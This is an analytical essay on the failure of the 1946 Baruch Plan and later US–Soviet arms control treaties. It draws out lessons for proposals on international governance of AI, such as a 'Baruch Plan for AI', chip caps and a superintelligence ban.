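Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in those years, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In recordings the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

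Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". But a civilian factory could switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection, partly because it would have revealed how low British stocks of war material had fallen. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

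Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report warning that more thorough inspection would catch more Soviet concealment but also disclose more American secrets. They argue that SALT I succeeded in 1972, where a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved in between. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

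The interwar cases are especially persuasive because the same governments, in the same years, reached agreements on the weapons they could count from outside but not on the others. Coe and Vaynman's claim about scale needs more caution. The three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming.

The theory fits the circumstances of 1946 better than it fits any surviving document. It also assumes that a good enough offer can persuade a state not to arm. If Stalin wanted the bomb for its own sake rather than to bargain with, even harmless inspections would not have produced an agreement.

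### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result, they argue, and only very different circumstances might have. They list several:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945
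- fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia
- parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find
- leaders far more worried about a long arms race
- an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet programme

Their judgement would still hold if any one American mistake were removed. Even if the United States had chosen a more skilful negotiator and left out the clause about the veto, the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory to inspection while the United States kept its bombs. Without the spy scandal, Truman might have had more freedom at home, but Stalin's bomb programme would have continued.

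The effect of Stalin's death is harder to assess. Summerscales notes that his successors also resisted Western inspectors for decades, which suggests that the objection was not his alone. But according to the New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman has since argued in a book that the uncertainty created by a change of leader can make arms control possible.

Some critics, at the time and later, thought the United States could have done better. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and criticised Washington for working through the UN instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. In 1972, Wu faulted American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. But Oppenheimer also wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential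 part of why the plan failed, and by mid-1947 he had asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

The strongest argument that a chance was missed is that nobody made a substantially better offer. The United States could have privately proposed to Stalin a date for ending bomb production, with an American disclosure in return for each early Soviet one. That would have addressed several causes of the failure at once. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with calling the failure "overdetermined". Still, such an offer would have required inspectors inside the Soviet Union and a Congress willing to give up the bomb. Full international control was very unlikely in 1946 on any terms, though the evidence from Moscow is too thin to call it impossible.

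### What each explanation implies

If the plan failed mainly because Stalin was determined to build the bomb, a government that wants international control has to act before its rival commits to the weapon. After that, it can only negotiate how many weapons each side will have and how they will use them. If American confidence in the nuclear monopoly mattered most, the leading state needs an honest estimate of its lead, and it has to let people outside the programme see and challenge the evidence.

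Wallace's objection implies that each side should give up something of similar value at each stage, and that the stronger side should say when it will disarm. Those who blame Baruch would choose a negotiator who knows the subject and will trade away minor points. The quarrels of 1946 are a reason to start negotiating while relations are still tolerable, and the propaganda is a reason to explore terms in private before announcing them.

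The trade-off implies that when inspection itself is dangerous, governments will need more than goodwill and skilful diplomacy. They would first have to find inspection methods that reveal less, or choose limits they can verify from outside.

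## What do writers on AI take from the 1946 plans?

Some writers on AI want to revive the plans of 1946, some treat their failure as a warning, and others cite them as proof that a government can adopt a radical idea. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. She found that scholars who write about the 1940s mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, though some also value it for widening the range of policies people are willing to discuss. She argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to know when a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

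### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The most literal attempt to revive the 1946 plan is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which the activist and entrepreneur Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024. A month earlier, Guerreschi (2024), in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, had called for an international authority and a shared laboratory that would build leading AI systems for its members. He put the long-term cost at $15 billion or more, and expected sovereign funds and private investors to finance the laboratory. The laboratory would mostly develop AI that people can control, but would also research superintelligence in case it had to develop it before a competitor did.

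The main parts of the 1946 plans have rough counterparts in this proposal:

| 1946 plans | Guerreschi's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| An Atomic Development Authority that runs dangerous plants and does research | An International AI Development Authority and a Global Public Interest AI Lab |
| Control of uranium and thorium | Early membership for states with key assets in the AI supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
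| No veto over punishment (Baruch only) | No vetoes in the assembly that writes the treaty, and more votes for richer, more populous and more powerful states |
| American disarmament at a late stage | The United States and China may join only together |

The analogy with the 1946 plans is weakest in its substitute for uranium. In 1946 the consultants wanted to make any mine outside the Authority's control illegal, whatever the ore was for. A comparable rule for AI would probably ban running more than a set number of advanced chips outside a licensed data centre, whatever the chips were used for. Hatz finds that proposals modelled on nuclear non-proliferation concentrate on chips, and a draft treaty on superintelligence does too. Guerreschi wants the supply-chain states involved mainly for their bargaining power over Washington and Beijing.

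His remedy follows from a doubtful explanation of why the plan failed. He writes that the Soviet Union answered Baruch with a "similar" proposal, and that the talks broke down because all five veto-holders had to agree. But the Soviet proposal, which Gromyko presented, left mines and plants in national hands. Four of the five veto-holders supported the American plan and only the Soviet Union refused it. No voting procedure could have made Stalin join.

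Guerreschi models the process for an AI treaty on the making of the US constitution. A few states met at Annapolis in 1786, others joined them, and nine states, and eventually all thirteen, ratified the constitution. Similarly, as few as seven countries would start the AI process, and the superpowers' approval would be "the end goal and not the starting point". But the constitution bound only the states that ratified it, and a superpower that stayed out of an AI treaty could keep building the systems the treaty was meant to control.

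He also cites the International Criminal Court, which began with a coalition of campaign groups and small states and gained 124 members, though not the United States, China or Russia. A court can do useful work without those three, but an authority meant to stop a race between the United States and China would need both countries to join.

Guerreschi has since adopted much the same view. In a fundraising appeal written before a visit to Washington planned for February 2026, he argued that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it too. He wrote that the decision was "all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Since Xi had repeatedly called for global AI governance, the coalition would focus on Trump.

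By then the coalition had more than 40 advisers and ten member organisations, including PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. It ran on about $7,500 a month from a $60,000 grant. Its main product is a memo of more than 350 pages on people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV. Guerreschi believes that most of them are privately uneasy about a race to superintelligence and could unite behind a treaty. The proposed treaty has also changed. It would now have to reliably prevent superintelligence, whereas the laboratory proposed in 2024 might have built it.

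Guerreschi lists well-known people who, he says, have independently "called for or endorsed" the Baruch model, and notes that they are not members. The list shows interest more than agreement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore". Guerreschi says only that Ian Hogarth, of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to it.

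### The scholarly case for international control

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) come to the 1946 plans by classifying the ways people have governed technologies with military uses and looking for the weaknesses of each. Governance below the level of the state, such as professional norms or company rules, is common and reduces some risks, but they conclude that it is not enough when someone can gain more from a harmful act than they would lose from their peers' disapproval.

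Emery-Xu and colleagues open with an example of why this worries them. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules, and within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. These researchers meant no harm, but professional norms would not restrain someone who did.

Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. They accept that it would cut deeply into national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may demand solutions on that scale. If weaker forms of governance cannot contain the danger, this is a good reason to keep studying international control, but it does not make a rival more likely to accept it. In 1946 the consultants made an equally serious case that nothing weaker would work, and no agreement followed.

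One practical advantage of returning to the Acheson–Lilienthal report instead of the Baruch Plan is that states would not have to settle the question of the veto first. The report left punishment out and relied on early warning. For AI, the warning would have to come early enough for other states to respond, and the new authority would need to estimate how long they would have.

### Would a revived plan look fairer to the weaker side?

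Soviet leaders objected that the American plan would preserve the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe report that *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on the plan why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarises, apply the point to AI, arguing that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

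One answer from advocates of a new plan is Guerreschi's 2024 proposal to admit the United States and China only together, so that neither has to bind itself first. That helps with signing, but the two sides in 1946 disagreed over what each would give up after signing, and in what order. Another answer, a shared laboratory, is better because the weaker side would gain access to technology it lacked. But the leading country would then have to share what it knows, the concession Americans put off longest in 1946.

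The best reply for those who want to ban superintelligence is that nobody has it yet. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so a ban would have required it to give up existing weapons, while the Soviet Union gave up the prospect of building them. Under a ban on superintelligence, neither side would give up anything it already has, so neither would have to trust the other's promise to disarm later. Such promises have become harder to believe since Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain.

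But a ban would still leave the two countries at different levels when it began. If the United States were ahead in chips and in the best existing systems, a halt would keep it ahead, and Chinese officials could raise the Soviet objection again. Guerreschi's campaign invites that objection, because his appeal describes the treaty as Trump's chance to "secure and future-proof US economic leadership, prevent Chinese dominance". Truman had a similar problem when he chose Baruch to reassure Congress, since terms that reassure Americans will look to a rival like an attempt to stay ahead.

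### The warning to act early

Writers on AI draw two different warnings from the Baruch Plan. One is that the chance for control passed when the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, so governments should propose international control of AI as soon as they can, before it is too late. The other is that comprehensive schemes fail, so governments should aim for less and not propose international control at all.

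In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats the years of American nuclear monopoly as an example of a temporary lead so large that the country holding it might have reshaped the world order. The United States could have threatened or attacked any rival's bomb programme, or used its lead to bargain for a strong international authority, as it tried to do with the Baruch Plan. On this view, the United States had a few years to choose, and a company or state that was first to superintelligence might face a similar choice with less time.

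People at the time considered both a treaty and an attack, and sometimes combined them. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a 1949 book by the military analyst George Eliot, who wanted the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for the United States to threaten war, as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think Truman's government held back partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the United States lacked the means. The country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them. The belief that time is running out can therefore lead to an attack as well as to a treaty, and those who urge early action on AI need to explain how they would prevent an attack.

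The other difficulty with this warning is that some people did act early, with little success. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. A 2015 study by Grace, which Hatz summarises, finds that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Bohr left his 1944 meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the meeting mainly suggested to Roosevelt that Bohr might be a security risk, while Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

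A defender of early action can fairly reply that these were private citizens whose advice no government took. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, described the problem of postwar control clearly in April 1945, but he and his colleagues were busy ending one war and settling the peace after another. Few officials knew about the bomb. Serious work on control began only after Hiroshima, so we cannot learn from the 1940s what an early government offer would have achieved.

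The year 1949 seems to be the wrong deadline, because Stalin ordered his crash programme in August 1945 and any later agreement would have had to stop a project already under way. In the plan's eightieth year, Summerscales's Los Alamos historian compared the present with September 1945, when it may already have been too late.

The bombing of Hiroshima also made politicians and the public willing to consider international control. It created support for the plan in the United States, but it hardened Stalin's decision to build a bomb. Advocates of an AI treaty must therefore either persuade governments without a disaster or wait for one, which may lead rivals to race harder. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, wrote in *Silicon Sovereigns* (January 2026) that there was still no evidence of AI's potential for harm as visceral as Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

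### The warning to aim lower

Chesterman's essay also offers a second example for those who think plans for total international control fail. He reviews a history of attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control, written by Waqar Zaidi, who also co-wrote the paper on lessons from the Baruch Plan. In the 1930s and early 1940s, British and American internationalists wanted an international air force to keep the peace. By 1944 enthusiasm had faded, and the governments that designed the United Nations settled for national units that the Security Council could call on. The UN Charter required members to negotiate the details "as soon as possible", but no state has concluded such an agreement.

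So two attempts to take a powerful technology out of national hands failed within a few years of each other, and were followed by more modest supervision of civil aviation and civil nuclear power respectively. Two failures are better evidence than one, but not twice as good, because both involved the same countries and the same worsening relations between them after 1945. Chesterman sees no appetite today even for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is much weaker than the Authority Baruch proposed. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members did not mention an agency and requested only a proposal for a coordinating office.

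Kissinger and Allison also dismiss total schemes for AI. The campaign group ControlAI accepts the advice to start small but wants governments to go further later. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends following the example of the SALT talks. Governments would begin with measures that build trust, such as shared technical standards and code repositories, and outside audits of AI systems. They would later set up an international organisation with ambitious aims, which would also fund beneficial uses of AI so that every member had a stake in it.

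The historical support for this sequence is thin. As ControlAI notes, the United States and the Soviet Union moved from SALT to deeper cuts, but they never reached international control, and half a century later Russia and the United States still had thousands of warheads. SALT also worked partly because satellites let each side check the other without much trust. Sharing code would require more trust, because it would show a rival how one's systems work. ControlAI calls the surrender of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic", which does not fit 1946, when the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and the United States would have had to hand over its plants.

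ControlAI's reason for not settling for less is stronger. After the plan failed, the world relied on deterrence and came close to nuclear war in 1962, 1983 and 1995. Anyone who prefers the later treaties because governments managed to sign them should also count the risks they left in place. If a single failure with AI could be irreversible, modest agreements might achieve their aims and still not be enough. This shows that failing to get international control was dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that a second attempt would succeed.

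### Radical ideas as official policy

Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful conclusion. They find it amazing that the debate on international control got as far as it did. No other weapon of the 1940s attracted proposals like these, and the UN Charter placed much lighter obligations on states. Yet within a year of Hiroshima, a version of the idea was official American policy. They say two conditions helped: a technology spectacular enough to change what seemed possible, and a feeling after the war that ordinary politics had failed.

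Given the 1946 plans, it is no longer a good objection to an AI treaty that no great power would ever propose such a thing. But a government risks much less by proposing a treaty than by carrying it out, especially if it expects its rival to refuse. Truman's administration had largely lost hope of agreement by mid-1946, about the time Baruch gave his speech. Zaidi and Dafoe don't claim that a radical proposal will succeed. They advise readers to learn from how people reasoned and made decisions in these years, since the outcome is only one case.

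They offer nine lessons, which fall into three groups:

- **What is achievable.** Radical proposals can become official policy. Agreement on a workable scheme is difficult all the same, and attempts at cooperation carry strategic, diplomatic, political and technological risks.
- **Who matters.** Supporters and opponents of control have mixed motives. Support from realists is possible and may be crucial. Public opinion has a powerful effect, and technical experts can shape policy, though their opponents may call them naive.
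- **How governments decide.** Secrecy and security will be central to the debate, and officials mostly muddle through, with poor information and one eye on domestic politics.

Three of these lessons, on realists, secrecy and experts, bear most directly on present campaigns for an AI treaty.

#### Support from realists

Zaidi and Dafoe use "realists" to mean people who think about international relations in terms of power and national interest. Even General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that there were two acceptable outcomes, either American supremacy or a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" to outlaw atomic weapons. Secretary of State Byrnes took up international control after finding that the bomb helped him little in bargaining with the Soviets. He also wanted to keep atomic policy in his department and away from Congress.

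Some supporters of international control had the power to turn a proposal into policy but abandoned the idea easily. Some of them mainly wanted public credit for trying. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest seeking allies among officials who are about to leave office and may be thinking of their legacy. Stimson made his case for approaching Moscow just before he retired.

Guerreschi's campaign seems to apply this advice. He offers Trump a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes" and a popular retirement in 2029. This is a reasonable way to get Trump to listen, but a president who joins for the prestige has little reason to persist once Beijing asks for a difficult concession. In 1946 Truman lost interest once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy, and Baruch gave up hope soon after the talks stalled.

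#### Secrecy

Secrecy gave Groves power in other ways besides his secret evidence for a long American monopoly. Security rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing that the Soviet Union could find good uranium and build a bomb fairly soon. Groves also cast doubt on the loyalty or discretion of several opponents, including Bohr, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that he withheld intelligence even from them.

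Groves was inconsistent about what to hide. In August 1945 he supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had built the bomb. He wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out what could be made public, and he wrongly assumed that the report would be little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Groves then removed a reference to an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors from the second edition, and Soviet readers found the deletion by comparing the two editions.

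Most Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could guard. In September 1945 about 70% did not want to share it, although 90% expected other countries to build a bomb soon anyway. Scientists explained that the basic science was already public, but this had little effect.

This history is a reason not to let the people who hold AI secrets also estimate how far ahead their country is. It also casts doubt on plans to gain time by keeping the technology secret. In a 2022 study summarised by Hatz, Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way, leaving the leading team little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up. Secrecy can still be useful in diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that leaders can sometimes make an offer in private that their own public would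 punish, as Richard Nixon did when he approached China.

#### Experts without political skill

The atomic scientists correctly predicted how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, which was the most important question of fact. They also wrote the most detailed plan for controlling the bomb, yet officials often dismissed them. George Kennan met a group of them in 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". After Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy from then on.

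In 1946 the scientists also put more effort into a dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run America's atomic programme than into examining the plans for international control. The dispute divided them, because Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer backed a bill that most of their colleagues opposed. They had no effective response when the spy scandal broke in February or when Truman appointed Baruch in March. Zaidi and Dafoe advise today's experts to learn how politics works and find allies, which they suggest may achieve more than further technical work.

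In his 2024 essay, Guerreschi proposed that Bengio and other leading AI scientists join political scientists to write an "Acheson–Lilienthal Report for AI". Oppenheimer and his colleagues finished the original report in March 1946, and Truman gave Baruch the authority to change it that month.

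## What made the US–Soviet treaties possible, and what did they achieve?

The treaties from 1963 onwards required much less of Washington and Moscow than the plans of 1946, but modest aims alone did not produce agreement. The Soviet Union refused a US proposal to freeze long-range missiles in 1964, and the two governments did not sign a freeze until 1972. Explanations for the change usually include the Cuban missile crisis, parity, mutual vulnerability, satellites and a shared wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each treaty depended on a different mix of these, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

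### The Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for thirteen days. Less than ten months later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. The timing suggests that the fright made both leaders, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, more eager to reach an agreement.

Talks on a test ban opened in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, when the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) explain the ban by the wish to protect citizens from fallout and do not connect it with the crisis.

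The crisis also didn't settle the main dispute, over underground tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted at least seven. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing.

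The Cuban missile crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more weapons, since they had backed down while far behind the United States. Their stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads to about 14,500 over the next ten years.

### Vulnerability came before parity

Parity means that two rivals are roughly equal in strength. Mutual vulnerability, the condition behind mutual assured destruction, does not require parity, because a country can be vulnerable to a much weaker rival. In 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet Kissinger and Allison report an American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if Kennedy launched a successful first strike.

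The test ban therefore did not require parity, but limits on missiles probably did. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved the American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for land-based long-range missiles built or under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States. The United States had more bombers and more warheads on long-range weapons, so each government could tell its generals that it was ahead in something.

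Coe and Vaynman explain the same change by better satellites. Satellites and Soviet forces both improved greatly between 1964 and 1972, so comparing those years cannot show which mattered more. China's position today is a better test. American satellites are far better than they were in 1972, but China still refuses to negotiate limits. China says it will not join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Beijing may have other reasons it does not give, but good satellites are evidently not enough when one side is far behind and catching up.

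Governments also had to accept that they were vulnerable. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Americans urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, arguing that these would only make both sides build more missiles. Kosygin objected that defensive weapons protected people and were not the cause of the arms race. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was already vulnerable in 1967, so it signed partly because its leaders had changed how they thought about defence.

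### What satellites could count

The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in 1960. Missile silos suited satellite surveillance because they take months to dig and cannot move. Kissinger and Allison write that the two governments first agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The 1972 agreements made this a legal duty and banned deliberate concealment from the other side's national technical means of verification.

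SALT I could do without inspectors, and so avoid the transparency–security trade-off, because satellites could photograph missile silos. But satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators limited silos but not warheads, which was the treaty's greatest weakness.

### Keeping the bomb from others

Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted more countries to have the bomb, and they could act on this shared interest without trusting each other much. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a "tacit partnership" in which the two governments, expecting a wave of new nuclear states, began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. China had tested its first bomb the year before. The negotiations led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

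*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar basis for a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely to exist until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

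Their comparison is useful, but the Baruch Plan and the NPT also differed in who had to give something up. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and the United States to give up its bombs eventually. The NPT let both keep their arsenals and put the strict obligation on everyone else. It was hardly fairer than Baruch's plan, but the countries it disadvantaged were not superpowers. The political scientist Robert Trager writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". That is too strong as a general rule, since the INF Treaty and START did limit the powerful, but it fits the NPT well.

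The comparison therefore supports two different lessons for AI. If the NPT depended on mutual vulnerability, Washington and Beijing would first have to believe that neither could win a race safely. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) for reaching that point through the threat of sabotage. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power could disable the other's AI infrastructure and so deter it from trying to dominate. If the NPT depended mainly on the superpowers' wish to keep others out, the two governments could agree much sooner to keep dangerous AI away from third countries and terrorists. But that agreement would leave their own race untouched, just as the NPT did with the US–Soviet arms race.

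### What happened to the number of warheads

The number of warheads is the simplest measure of what the treaties achieved. In the table below, the American figures up to 1986 come from totals the US government later declassified. The Soviet figures are outside estimates and could be wrong by thousands. The table leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, as far as the estimates allow.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Together |
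|---|---|---|---|
| 1946, the Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1962, the Cuban crisis | about 25,500 | about 3,300 | about 29,000 |
| 1972, SALT I | about 26,500 | about 14,500 | about 41,000 |
| 1986, the peak | about 23,300 | about 40,000 | about 63,000 |
| 2026 | about 4,000 | about 4,000 | about 8,000 |

The figures for 2026 come from Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), which cites expert estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which also counts retired warheads, estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian, according to Defence24's *A race run in the shadows* (2026).

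In the fourteen years after SALT I, the combined number of US and Soviet nuclear warheads rose by about half, entirely because the Soviet stockpile grew. The American stockpile shrank as the United States retired older short-range weapons, even though it was putting more warheads on its long-range missiles. The large reductions came only after 1986, and they cut the combined total by nearly nine-tenths.

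### The SALT I loophole

SALT I allowed the long-range arsenals to grow because it limited launchers but not warheads. A country with 1,000 silos and one warhead on each missile could replace every missile with one that carried three. It would then have 3,000 warheads in the same silos without breaking the treaty.

The United States had already begun putting multiple warheads on its missiles in 1970. Its new Minuteman III carried three, each of which could hit a different target. By the mid-1970s, these missiles filled 550 of the 1,054 American silos. The other 504 held single-warhead missiles, so the total rose from 1,054 warheads to 2,154. The Soviet Union had larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and it later put up to ten on each of its 308 heaviest.

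The extra warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fires all 1,000 can destroy only 500 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and the other side with 500. With three-warhead missiles, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate, so neither side could count on winning this way. But the ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, was meant to make a first strike less attractive, and the new missiles undermined that aim.

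The Americans had a lead in this technology in 1972 and did not want to bargain it away. Kissinger, who led the negotiations with Moscow, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like.

Later negotiators closed much of the gap. START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that the missiles carried no more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. But *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS, points out that warheads in storage remained outside the limit, even though either side could deploy them fairly quickly. By the estimates Fox News cites, each country has deployed about 1,700 long-range warheads out of roughly 4,000, so the treaty left more than half of each arsenal uncapped.

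A cap on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness as SALT I. A state could stay within the cap and still replace each chip with a faster one, or find ways to train a more capable system with the same compute.

### Gains, and how much the treaties deserve credit

The test ban had the clearest result. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere and did not resume. France and China, which had not signed, continued for some years, so it is reasonable to credit the treaty with most of the drop in fallout.

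Non-proliferation is harder to judge. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and Kissinger and Allison count 186 that have promised in the NPT not to acquire it. The treaty probably helped, since a government that joins has to accept inspections and would face consequences if caught breaking the rules. But much else also discouraged countries from building the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to want their own weapons, and the bomb was expensive and difficult to make. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, calls the stigma that the treaty created only one of several safeguards, and warns that AI will be easier to copy once someone has developed it. Trager notes that some scholars think the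 treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology brought certain countries closer to a bomb.

The treaties get too much credit for the cuts after 1987. *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a *Foreign Affairs* article, attributes a fall of about 80% in the two stockpiles to arms control agreements. But the INF Treaty eliminated fewer than 2,700 missiles, and START and New START limited deployed weapons without requiring either side to destroy warheads. Some of the deepest cuts were made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded with similar measures eight days later. The Soviet Union collapsed that December. The United States and Russia no longer expected to fight each other,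 and would probably have retired thousands of weapons even without the treaties.

The better evidence that the treaties worked comes from years when relations were bad. After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions, both countries kept reducing their forces to meet New START's limits. According to TASS, the United States met them in September 2017 and Russia in February 2018. The two governments had little goodwill towards each other by then, so the reductions are hard to explain without the treaty.

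#### Luck

The near-accidents are evidence that the treaties did not make the world safe. Two of the close calls on ControlAI's list, given earlier, happened after SALT I. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before anyone had worked out what it was.

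The treaties did little to prevent mistakes like these, because they limited how many weapons each side had but put few limits on how quickly it could fire them. Defence24, citing SIPRI, reports that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert.

The 78 years without war between nuclear powers, which Kissinger and Allison see as a reason for hope, are only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years would have been about 45% (0.99 to the power of 80). At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so we can't confidently infer from it which risk we faced.

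### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

Since February 2026, no treaty has limited the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. According to TASS, this is the first time since 1972 that the two countries have had no such agreement in force.

| Agreement | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
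| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992), which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
| New START (2010) | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START broke down in steps. Russia closed its bases to American inspectors in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would stay within the limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and they had already done so in 2021. Russia offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty expired, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for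 arms control, said that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", as Fox News reported.

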